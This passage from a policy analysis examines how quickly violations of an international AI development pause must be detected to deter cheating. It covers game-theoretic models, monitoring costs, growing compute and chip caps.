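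Birch needed two more months of computing to turn the model into a permanent lead. If it kept a copy of the model and later obtained another 100,000 chips, it could resume that work. For this second violation, A would be only two months. With L still at three months, w would be minus one month, so Alder would be too late even if it discovered the violation on the day it began. Switching off the hidden chips is therefore not enough once training has ended. Inspectors would also have to check what Birch runs on its permitted chips and keep looking for hidden ones.

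Alder could also benefit from how easy models are to copy. If Birch had to hand over its model, Alder would immediately have an equally good one. Between states, theft could have the same effect. But if the agreement was meant to prevent anyone from having such a model, giving it to a second party would make matters worse.

### Chips that can go back to work

Aarne and Petrie compare two ways of using their security processors. Under a monitoring-only agreement, the processors report what the chips are doing, but the owners can still run whatever they like. Under a chip-enforced agreement, the processors block forbidden work, such as a training run above the limit, and nobody can change the rules without the signatures of all or most of the parties.

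Monitoring alone lets Alder restart as soon as it decides to, but it also lets Birch switch all its chips to forbidden use overnight. A company with 1.5 million H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^27 operations in 19 days. Aarne and Petrie call this available capacity a "compute overhang" and warn that if the agreement collapsed, both sides might rush to use methods it had prohibited.

With enforced rules, Birch has to defeat the locks first. If that means tampering with each chip by hand, a workshop that unlocks 100 chips a day needs 100 days to unlock 10,000. A run of 10^26 operations on those chips then takes another 292 days. But a flaw in the processors' software might let Birch unlock all its chips at once. Alder's chips would still be locked, and Birch might be able to block the update that would unlock them. If it did, L would include the time Alder needed to break its own locks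 or obtain chips without them.

For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think a monitoring-only agreement would probably be more stable, since the first to cheat would gain less of a head start. They make an exception if a short burst of unrestricted computing could be decisive before anyone responded. With nearly instant monitoring, the burst would have to be decisive within hours, which they did not find very plausible in 2025.

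Their argument is much weaker for violations that the processors do not report. Suppose Birch trains on unregistered chips and Alder takes seven months to find out. If Alder can then restart immediately instead of after three months, Birch's head start falls from ten months to seven.

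## Whether cheating pays

Birch might still start its secret run even if it fully expected that Alder would detect it, provided it gained enough before Alder found out and lost little afterwards.

Economists have studied the same problem in cartels. Firms that agree to keep prices high can each sell more by secretly discounting, and the others may notice only that their own sales have fallen. Stigler (1964) traced the success or failure of cartels to how hard their agreements are to police, which is largely a problem of information. A secret training run poses the same problem, but it may also end the contest altogether.

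### Steady gains until the response

Suppose a party earns V_coop a year while both sides comply. If it cheats, it earns a larger amount, V_cheat, for the period D + L until the response takes effect. It then earns V_race for as long as both sides race.

Income that arrives later is worth less to most people and governments. With a discount rate of r, a payment t years away counts for e^(−rt) of its face value, so at r = 0.1 a payment in ten years counts for 37 per cent. Complying forever is then worth V_coop/r, and cheating is worth

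[V_cheat × (1 − e^(−r(D + L))) + V_race × e^(−r(D + L))] / r

Setting the two equal gives the longest delay at which cheating does not pay:

D + L = (1/r) × ln[(V_cheat − V_race) / (V_cheat − V_coop)]

If V_cheat is 3.2, V_coop is 2.5 and V_race is 1.0, the logarithm is about 1.15. At r = 0.1 a year, the other side has 11.5 years to discover the violation and respond. At r = 1 a year, it has 14 months, so if responding takes three months, 11 months remain to discover the violation.

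This assumes that the cheater knows exactly how long it has. If discovery is equally likely in any month and the response is immediate, the mean lag can be nearly twice as long and still deter cheating: 21 years at r = 0.1 and 26 months at r = 1. Uncertainty about the date helps deter cheating because an early discovery would hurt the cheater more than an equally late one would help it.

### Why the prospect of a decisive lead acts like impatience

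A government might give little weight to the distant future because somebody may soon build a system that settles the contest. The threat of a long race after cheating is then a weak deterrent, since the race may end before it hurts anyone. Without that prospect, a discount rate of 1 looks absurd for a government, because it makes next year's income worth only 37 per cent of this year's.

Suppose that, in any short period, there is a constant chance of such a system arriving. The later benefits of the truce and the later costs of the race both matter only if it has not arrived yet, so the arrival rate adds to r. For a government that would otherwise use r = 0.1, the tolerable delay shrinks quickly:

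| Chance of a decisive system within a year | Effective r | Longest tolerable D + L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 11.5 years |
| 18% | 0.3 | 3.8 years |
| 59% | 1 | 14 months |
| 85% | 2 | 7 months |

Even these figures are too generous, because they leave out any increase in the cheater's own chance of building the decisive system through the secret programme. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), includes that effect. In its model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and one of them eventually builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for people at most or all economic and military tasks. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still builds AGI first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected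 loss c from the greater danger.

When the countries choose once and for all, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. It is worth doing if

(0.5 − x) × (first prize − second prize) > c

This is the prisoner's dilemma that Alder and Birch face. If c is larger than the left-hand side, the countries are in a coordination game instead. Each will then hold back if it expects the other to, but it is also stable for both to race.

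Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. In one version, both hold back until somebody accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. A cheater has the faster pace to itself for a single round, so the length of a round plays the part of D + L. Leaving out the smaller profits that countries make from AI along the way, their condition for stable restraint reduces to

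(chance that AGI arrives within the round) × (0.5 − x) × (first prize − second prize) < c

If the first prize is 10, the second prize is 2, x = 0.2 and c = 1, accelerating is worth 2.4 and costs 1, so without any response both countries race. With a response, both can hold back if the chance that AGI arrives before the response is less than 42 per cent. If the chance of AGI arriving is 5 per cent a month, the response can take up to ten and a half months, slightly longer than the ten months it took to stop Birch. At 10 per cent a month, it can take only five.

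### One prize for the winner

Aarne and Petrie leave out income along the way and consider only who wins. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of both losing and catastrophe at 0. U(W) is the value of winning the race, P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the chance that a country wins if it is the first to defect. (Their D stands for defecting first, not for the detection lag.) Cheating does not pay if

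U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

They suggest that U(W) might be at most 1.5 and P(doom) at least 0.1. Cheating is then a bad bet as long as the cheater's chance of winning is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74. If Alder discovers the violation at once, the race is roughly even and the cheater's chance is about 0.5. The longer Alder takes to discover it, the closer that chance gets to 1.

To turn this into a requirement for monitoring, suppose that a cheater is certain to win unless the other side detects the cheating in time, in which case the cheater has an even chance. If q is the chance of timely detection, the cheater's chance of winning, P(W|D), is 1 − q/2.

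| U(W) | P(doom) | Highest P(W\|D) at which cheating does not pay | Timely detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 52% |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.37 | Not even 100% is enough |

The value of winning, U(W), matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A country that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would put U(W) between 2 and 10, while a country content with what it has would put it near 1. For P(doom), they can at least cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent.

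If a race is dangerous enough, a country would not cheat even if it were sure to win. To find how dangerous, set P(W|D) to 1. The condition becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, which rearranges to

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as P(doom) > 1/U(W), which does not follow from their inequality. The two versions agree only when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 per cent, but the printed version gives 67 per cent. When U(W) is 5, the correct threshold is 80 per cent, but the printed version gives 20 per cent. The printed version therefore wrongly implies that countries need less fear of catastrophe to resist a bigger prize. Their limit of 0.74 comes from the original inequality, so the error does not affect it.

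A more serious weakness, which they acknowledge, is that the model treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. If losing is instead worth 0.5, cheating carries less risk, and the highest tolerable chance of winning falls from 0.74 to 0.61.

The same inequality shows whether a leading country would sign. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning an open race would get 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the 1 it would get from the agreement. It would stay out unless P(doom) were above about 17 per cent or the other side offered it better terms.

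### When monitoring costs money

Gan adds the cost of monitoring to the calculation. Each government values survival at 1 and sole control over advanced AI at 4. The two would share that control equally under a truce or in an open race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither side develops further, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Development costs 0.8, and pausing costs 0.2.

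| What happens | Calculation for one government | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats and the other side does not respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other side cheats | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These are totals for a single period, not yearly incomes. With a detection rate of m per month and a response window of w, a cheater escapes with probability e^(−mw) and collects 3.2. Otherwise the other side resumes the race, and the cheater gets 1.0. Complying is at least as good if

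e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

which means that m must be at least ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383. With a window of 12 months, the minimum is 0.032 discoveries a month, or a mean lag of 31 months.

Each government will also accept only a limited amount of monitoring. The agreement is worth 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 more to each of them than racing. In Gan's example, monitoring at a rate of m discoveries a month costs each government 27m, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed for deterrence costs each government less than 1.5. The minimum here costs 0.86, so the condition is met.

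### Deterring a violation takes less than stopping one

With a mean detection lag of 31 months and a window of 12, the chance of timely detection is only 32 per cent. That is still enough to deter cheating, because being caught leaves the cheater 1.5 worse off than complying, while escaping leaves it only 0.7 better off. But a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time, so an agreement with this much monitoring fails any sensible version of the timely-detection test.

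To detect 90 per cent of violations in time, m would have to be ln(10)/12, or 0.19 a month. That is six times as much monitoring, and at Gan's prices it would cost each government 5.2 to protect a gain of 1.5. The most monitoring the parties would pay for would detect 49 per cent of violations in time.

But more monitoring also helps when governments doubt each other. Deterrence assumes that each government expects the other to comply. If Alder suspects that Birch is already cheating, Alder may want to cheat too, to avoid a payoff of 0.6. The last column of the table, derived from the same payoffs, shows how confident Alder would have to be that Birch will comply before complying became the better choice.

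| Timely detection | Mean lag (12-month window) | Cost to each party | A violation succeeds | Confidence needed in the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 31 months | 0.86 | 68% | 100% |
| 50% | 17 months | 1.56 | 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 7.5 months | 3.62 | 20% | 7% |
| 90% | 5.2 months | 5.18 | 10% | 3% |

If monitoring is only just good enough to deter cheating, the slightest doubt about the other side is enough to undo the agreement. With a 50 per cent chance of timely detection, Alder would comply even if it thought Birch was probably cheating. Gan notes that both sides could still end up racing at any level of monitoring, as they could in the RAND model. So governments that distrust each other have reason to buy more monitoring than deterrence requires, if they can bring the price down. In this example, the price would have to fall by about 70 per cent to make a 90 per cent chance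 of timely detection affordable.

Deterrence is the harder test to pass if discovery leads only to an order to stop, because a caught cheater then returns to the truce payoff of 2.5. Even with a 95 per cent chance of timely detection, cheating would be worth 0.05 × 3.2 + 0.95 × 2.5, or slightly more than 2.5. If the response left the cheater with nothing, a 22 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating.

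### Whether the other side would really resume the race

Birch will fear Alder's response only if it believes Alder would carry it out. By the time Alder discovers the violation, resuming the race can no longer deter it, so Alder will race only if racing is then better than waiting.

In Gan's example it is, but not by much: racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. By racing, a government recovers half the control over advanced AI, which is worth 1.2 after allowing for the chance that nobody survives. Against this, it pays 0.6 more in costs and raises the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 40 per cent, which costs it another 0.2. In general, the threat is credible if

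(chance of surviving a race) × (value of the control recovered) > extra costs + (added risk of catastrophe) × (value of survival)

If the risk of catastrophe in a two-sided race were above 53 per cent instead of 40, the injured government would do better to let the cheater win. Birch could work this out too, and no amount of monitoring would then deter it. Gan finds that this happens with the risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. The threat to race becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable.

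The more dangerous AI is, the more both sides gain from restraint, but the less believable it is that either would respond to a violation by racing. This is awkward for anyone who supports an agreement because of the danger. Sabotage or economic sanctions might be more credible threats when the danger is great, since neither requires the injured side to build the dangerous system itself.

A cheater may be just as afraid of losing control of superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) estimates how bad that loss would have to be before a state preferred to pause. It measures the harm, C, against a safe victory worth 1, and assumes that racing to superintelligence carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. For each state, its formulas give a value of C above which the state pauses if its rival pauses, and a higher value above which it pauses even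 if its rival races.

When two states are equally capable, the loser would gain nothing, and there is little uncertainty about who would win, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each would race if the other raced and hold back if the other held back, so the threat to respond is credible. Above 8.9, neither would race whatever the other did, so the threat would not be credible, but neither side would need it.

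The trouble comes when the states are unequal. If one state's lead is large enough that it wins 88 per cent of the time when both follow the same policy, it will pause even against a racing rival once C is above 1.4, because it has a good chance of winning safely. The weaker state will not hold back until C is above 3.6. Between these values, the weaker state races, knowing that the leader will not respond. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion".

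The model probably makes pausing look too attractive. In this example, a leader that pauses while its rival races still wins 62 per cent of the time, which fits careful development better than a halt. A leader that stopped development would have more to fear from a racing rival and so more reason to respond. The model also leaves out detection, since each state chooses only once. It can show which governments would want to respond to a rival's racing, but not how quickly they would have to detect it.

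### Penalties that leave the lead untouched

The models so far assume that governments calculate whether cheating pays. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes instead that developers copy whoever seems to be doing well, an approach from evolutionary biology. In each round of the race, a developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them. Ignoring them makes it s times as fast but brings a risk, p, of a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained.

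When the final prize is large and close, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p, an unsafe developer's risk of disaster, is greater than 1 − 1/s, where s is its speed. But safe behaviour spreads only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 comes from adding up what each type of developer wins on average against both types of rival. A safe developer wins half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one, so its total is three times as large before allowing for its speed and its risk of disaster.

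If ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between these thresholds, everybody would be better off if all developers were careful, but carelessness takes over. The problem gets worse with more than two developers, because a single careless one is enough to take the prize.

Han and colleagues also include a chance in each round that the unsafe developer is caught and loses that round's income. This makes little difference in a short race, because the developer still wins the prize. It matters much more in a long race, where most of the money comes from products sold along the way. A fine on current sales would have the same weakness if it were used to punish a secret training run. It might deter a company that expected years of ordinary business, but not one that expected to win outright within months.

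A penalty that slows the cheater down is more effective. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), safe developers can slow an unsafe one by slowing themselves equally. If they are willing to stop it completely, which also stops the punisher, safety wins out over carelessness whenever p is above 33 per cent. Copying the other side's carelessness, which is closer to resuming the race, does not help in a short race. The careless developer is already ahead by then, and Alder would also have restarted too late.

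Han and colleagues warn that strong penalties can also suppress fast development when the risk is low enough to be worth taking. An AI agreement that set its limits too low would have the same effect.

### Payoffs that nobody knows

The figure of 32 per cent depends on the values in Gan's example, for which, as the paper says, there is no evidence. The value of control matters most. Changing it while leaving everything else alone gives the following:

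| Value of sole control (survival = 1) | Timely detection needed to deter | Mean lag (12-month window) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 52 months |
| 4 | 32% | 31 months |
| 8 | 50% | 17 months |
| 16 | 60% | 13 months |

In this model, the requirement never exceeds 70 per cent, however large the prize, because a bigger prize also raises the value of the half a country would get under the agreement, and cheating puts that half at greater risk. Aarne and Petrie's model has no such ceiling because it holds the value of cooperation at 1 while the value of winning grows, as if the prize could grow without making a country's share under the agreement worth more.

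The designers of an agreement therefore can't look up the required detection rate, and they also have to guess how the other side sees the stakes. One government may fear losing control of AI while the other regards that fear as a trick to slow it down. Monitoring that would deter the first government might not deter the second. Abraham and colleagues assume instead that both countries see the benefits and dangers the same way.

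Birch's opinion of the monitoring matters as much as the monitoring itself. Suppose Alder has a 40 per cent chance of catching Birch in time. Cheating is then worth 2.3 on average, less than the 2.5 from complying. But if Birch believes the chance is only 10 per cent, it will expect 3.0 and cheat, and will succeed 60 per cent of the time. A government that keeps a good source secret protects it but loses some deterrence.

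### Decisions inside a government

Of these models, only those of Han and colleagues allow for a party that miscalculates, and none allows for a party that is internally divided. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration also plays a domestic game, with an election every four years. That can change whether cheating pays, even if the president is perfectly rational.

With the yearly payoffs from the first model, a president who has two years left in office and cares about nothing afterwards gets 2 × 2.5 = 5 from complying. Cheating is worth more to them if D + L is longer than about 16 months. For a government that cared about the indefinite future and used r = 0.1, the threshold would be 11.5 years. A chief executive who expects to sell their shares soon is in the same position as the president.

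An official or a laboratory director might also cheat without the knowledge of the country's leaders. That person would get the credit if the project succeeded, while the whole country would suffer from the race that followed discovery. A threat against the country would deter that person only if the country's own leaders were watching for cheating. Personal penalties might be a stronger deterrent.

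Because of such cases, the designers should allow for some violations that deterrence would not prevent. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a party cheats regardless of the odds, the minimum monitoring for deterrence leaves a 3.4 per cent chance of a successful breakout. Monitoring with a 90 per cent chance of timely detection reduces this to 0.5 per cent. Whether the difference is worth six times the monitoring depends on how bad a breakout would be. If it could be irreversible, the timely-detection test seems the better guide to how much monitoring is needed, since the deterrence test gives only the minimum that could work.

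### Findings that are sometimes wrong

Gan assumes that every finding is true and that everyone accepts it. Members of a cartel rarely have that certainty, because a firm that loses customers can't be sure whether a rival has cheated or business is just bad. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to playing with a die that may be loaded. Suppose a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 but loses 20. With a fair die, the chance of losing at least 20 is about 8 per cent. If the player keeps going and loses 40 out of 100, the chance of a result at least that bad is only 2 per cent.

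A government watching ambiguous signals faces the same choice between acting early and waiting until it is sure. False accusations also weaken deterrence, because a party that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to do so.

In Gan's example, a 10 per cent chance that a false alarm ends the agreement and starts a race, even though both sides are complying, lowers the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.35. The chance of timely detection needed to deter cheating rises from 32 to 39 per cent, while the highest chance for which monitoring is still worthwhile to the parties falls from 49 to 45 per cent. If the chance of a false alarm ending the agreement is above about 16 per cent, no amount of monitoring is both enough to deter cheating and worthwhile.

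Faster reporting does not always make cooperation easier. In the first model, only the product of the discount rate r and the delay D + L matters, so halving the delay helps exactly as much as halving the discount rate. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows that this equivalence holds when the partners can observe each other perfectly. When they can't, a lower discount rate still makes cooperation easier, but a shorter reporting lag makes it harder if the discount rate is low.

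This result may not carry over to AI, because a government that expects a decisive system within a year or two has a high effective interest rate. Such a government can't spend years collecting evidence. It could still receive reports every day and decide in advance how many suspicious ones it needs before it acts. It could inspect after the first suspicious report and race only after confirming a violation.

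## How growing compute shortens the time to respond

The calculations so far use a fixed response window, but an agreement that lasts for years may begin with a long window and end with a short one. Many proposals would freeze AI capability while letting companies keep buying chips to serve their customers. A party that cheats in the third year then has far more chips than one that cheats in the first.

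Suppose a country can secretly divert 10,000 H100-equivalents when the agreement begins, enough to finish a run of 10^26 operations in 292 days. If its stock of chips grows fourfold a year and it can always divert the same share, the same run would take 73 days if started a year later and 18 days if started two years later.

### The same gap, closed faster

Gan built the two-country model from the earlier sections to study this effect. The follower is six months behind when both countries pause, and compute doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns, so four times as many chips make it only twice as fast. The follower's own research could therefore double in speed each year. Copying from the leader doesn't speed up, because it depends only on the size of the gap.

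A follower that cheats from the first day catches up in 12 months. One that complies for two years and then cheats catches up in 5.74 months. It starts out only about 1.6 times as fast as the first-day cheater, because most early progress comes from copying, but it is nearly three times as fast by the end, when there is nothing left to copy. During the two years of compliance, benchmarks would show it exactly as far behind as when the parties signed.

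Suppose the parties aim to discover any violation within a year, which matches the catch-up time at the start of the agreement. A violation begins after 12 months of compliance, and inspectors discover it ten months later. They have met their goal, but the follower overtook the leader 8.61 months into the violation.

A goal that includes a probability fails more gradually. In the next table, the response takes three months, as Alder's did. The parties buy enough monitoring at the start for a 90 per cent chance of timely discovery and never improve it.

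| Violation starts | Catch-up time (A) | Response window (w) | Chance of timely discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12.0 months | 9.0 months | 90% |
| After 6 months | 10.3 months | 7.3 months | 84% |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months | 5.6 months | 76% |
| After 18 months | 7.1 months | 4.1 months | 65% |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months | 2.7 months | 50% |

To keep the chance at 90 per cent, the parties would have to cut the mean detection lag from 3.9 months at the start to about five weeks after two years.

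### Why cooperation ends at month 18.9

Better monitoring could compensate for the shrinking window if the parties were willing to pay for it. In Gan's example, deterrence needs at least 0.383/w discoveries a month, where w is the window in months, and neither government will pay for more than 0.056. The required rate rises as the window shrinks, and below 6.89 months it exceeds what either government will pay for. With an immediate response, the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9.

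At month 18, each government still gets 1.04 from the agreement after paying for monitoring, slightly more than the 1.0 it would get from racing. By month 24 the agreement is worth only 0.70, so both governments would rather race than pay for monitoring, even though monitoring could still deter cheating.

The date depends heavily on the price of monitoring and the speed of the response:

| Price of monitoring | Immediate response | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
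|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| Baseline | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | Never starts | Never starts | Never starts |

The pause in this example lasts 36 months. A cheater who started after month 31.8 could not catch up before the pause ended, so the first entry covers the whole period in which a breakout could succeed. At the baseline price, each month of response delay shortens the agreement by about four months. With Alder's three-month response, the agreement would end at about month 7, by the same equations. A government that wants a long pause may therefore gain more by preparing its response in advance than by adding another round of inspections.

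Cooperation also ends sooner if compute grows faster. In Gan's model, it would end at month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months instead of every six. The six-month baseline is already faster than the recent growth in computing capacity, which was 2.6-fold a year. If the model is refitted to that rate, cooperation ends at about month 26.

Nobody knows which rate will apply. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted a slowdown, because investors would want returns before they built more and bigger projects take longer to finish. But in November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity of Broadcom's TPU shipments had doubled in one quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The length of a full-speed race matters much less than the rate. Doubling it from 18 to 36 months moves Gan's date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

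### Rivals that are nearly equal

The leader has time because the follower has few chips of its own and so finishes slowly. Gan also considers followers that start six months behind but rely less on copying. If copying supplies 61 per cent of the follower's initial progress instead of 81 per cent, the catch-up time at the start falls from 12 months to 9.1 and cooperation ends at month 8. At 41 per cent, cooperation ends at month 2.5.

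A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either government would pay for at the baseline price. At half that price, a window of 3.45 months is enough, so an agreement could start, but it would last only about five months.

Two equally capable sides have to define a decisive lead as a number of months of full-speed progress, Δ. A secret programme that starts d months into the pause takes

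τ = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

months to gain that lead, where γ is the growth rate of research speed, about 0.058 a month. At the start of the pause, τ equals Δ. It then falls towards zero:

| Decisive lead (Δ) | Time needed at the start | At month 12 | At month 24 | Cooperation ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months | Never starts |
| 9 months | 9.0 months | 5.1 months | 2.7 months | Month 5.7 |
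| 12 months | 12.0 months | 7.0 months | 3.9 months | Month 12.4 |
| 18 months | 18.0 months | 11.2 months | 6.5 months | Month 22.8 |

The same formula applies to a leader that cheats. In the main example, the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond, which is generous because the leader's chips multiply too. If a 12-month lead is decisive and the leader's secret programme also speeds up, cooperation ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

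Unequal stakes can also shorten the agreement. If the leader would win 55 per cent of the control over advanced AI in an open race, the follower gains less from the agreement and has more reason to break it. Cooperation then ends at month 10.8.

### An agreement that cannot start yet

These dates assume that a race has a 40 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the chance is 80 per cent, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the threat to resume the race becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research. From then until month 10.4, the agreement is supportable at the baseline price. For the first six months, something else, such as the threat of sabotage or sanctions, would have to restrain the parties.

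A lower risk of catastrophe doesn't necessarily help. Gan also tries a case in which a race has only a 28 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The threat is credible from the first day, but the governments gain less from avoiding a race, so they are willing to pay for monitoring only until month 0.1. If monitoring cost half as much, they would pay for it until month 5.3.

### Tighter goals and shorter pauses

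The most direct remedy is to tighten the detection goal as the catch-up time falls. *AI breakout time*, an essay on how to enforce a pause, proposes limits under which a skilled, well-funded team would need at least a set period to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. Regulators would lower the limits whenever progress shortened that period. Negotiators took the same approach with Iran's centrifuges, but nobody can calculate AI progress as reliably as enrichment.

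Meeting the tighter goals also costs money. In Gan's example, the price of monitoring would have to fall by about a sixth by month 24 for the agreement to remain worthwhile. Even then, a violation would succeed about two-thirds of the time, as it would at the start.

Lower limits would also give inspectors more to check. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that notable models above 10^26 operations would increase from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. At some point a dangerous run may be too small to find. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post introducing Koopmanschap and Barten's study of hidden data centres, asks whether every enforcement policy has such a breakdown point.

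A shorter pause avoids the problem by ending before a late cheater can catch up. With Gan's numbers, monitoring is worthwhile until month 18.9, and a follower that starts cheating at that point needs another 6.89 months to catch up. If the response were immediate, a pause of just under 26 months would therefore leave no period in which a breakout was both feasible to attempt and likely to succeed. But the parties would lose the safety research that a longer pause allows. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe after a pause that both sides respect falls from 7 per cent for a 24-month pause to 2.3 per cent for a 36-month one.

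Those percentages apply if the first country to build the most advanced system can end the danger from the other's programme. If it can't, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79 per cent, mostly because the follower does less safety research and still has to finish its own dangerous stretch of development.

### Matching each other's safety research

To address that weakness, the agreement could also commit the follower to as much safety research as the leader does. Gan finds that this would cut the risk after a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the payoff example lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 per cent to 6.8 per cent. This raises the value of the truce from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and the governments will pay for more monitoring. They can then tolerate a window as short as 5.44 months, so the agreement lasts until month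 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

Inspectors would have to check the safety research too, and the benefit disappears if that raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent. They would also have to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026) face this difficulty in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which proposes that companies report how they use their chips and that auditors verify the reports. They would count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety, but they concede there are many edge cases. If a follower's safety research made its models more capable, the gap would shrink while both sides complied.

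Larsen and Dean would limit capability research to 15 per cent of a company's compute. They roughly estimate that a limit starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive speed-up of AI progress by a year. The limit would slow legal research but not the growth in chips. A company that broke the rule could immediately switch the chips serving its customers to research, so the plan needs quick detection for the same reason as Gan's pause.

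### Capping the number of chips

A limit on chips addresses the cause of the shrinking window more directly. The next table applies Gan's equations to several growth rates, starting from the first day of the pause. The last two rows treat a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms as if it tripled the number of chips.

| Growth during the pause | Catch-up time at the start | At month 12 | At month 24 | Window falls below 6.89 months |
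|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips grow fourfold a year (Gan's baseline) | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months | Month 18.9 |
| Chips grow twofold a year | 13.3 months | 11.3 months | 9.4 months | About month 42 |
| No new chips | 15.1 months | 15.1 months | 15.1 months | Never |
| No new chips, algorithms improve threefold | 12.5 months | 9.6 months | 7.1 months | About month 25 |
| Chips grow fourfold, algorithms improve threefold | 10.4 months | 5.7 months | 2.5 months | About month 9 |

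Halving the number of doublings a year would be enough to protect a 36-month pause if algorithms did not improve. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the group Forethought, makes a more alarming version of the argument for a cap. It examines the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a proposal for the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under that plan, governments would hold back software from about 2030 while compute grew roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

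The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Gan's window shrinks far more slowly because it is the time a follower needs to reach a frozen frontier, and much of that time goes into copying. If Forethought is right about the explosion, a detection delay of a few days could be too long by the end of the plan.

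Most of that growth comes early, however. Forethought quotes the plan's projection that compute would grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040. The second row of the table fits those years better than Gan's baseline does.

Forethought leans towards stopping hardware growth first and letting software advance slowly. If that proved a mistake, governments could add chips later, whereas few would agree to destroy data centres they had already built. Forethought admits that extra compute may make AI safer, because developers can run large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people cannot follow. A secret project could also steal software more easily than hardware.

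A cap also needs a definition of "chip" that is kept up to date. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A's designers think that if production of consumer hardware were on track to roughly double, regulators might have to cap it or redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. With fewer legal chips in the world, any hidden ones would give a cheater a larger advantage.

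### Better algorithms under a chip cap

The fourth row of the table shows how much of a cap's benefit better algorithms could cancel. Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, estimated how much compute each had taken to develop, and concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise found that hardware limits might slow progress but could not prevent all of it.

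DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while a version of Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* But the innovations that helped most worked best at large scale, so a small hidden project might have gained less from them.

Other evidence suggests that a cap would also slow improvements in algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, which has grown exponentially since 2019, along with compute. In their model, spending on compute also pays for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so progress slows in proportion when compute growth slows. If that is right, the fourth row is too pessimistic.

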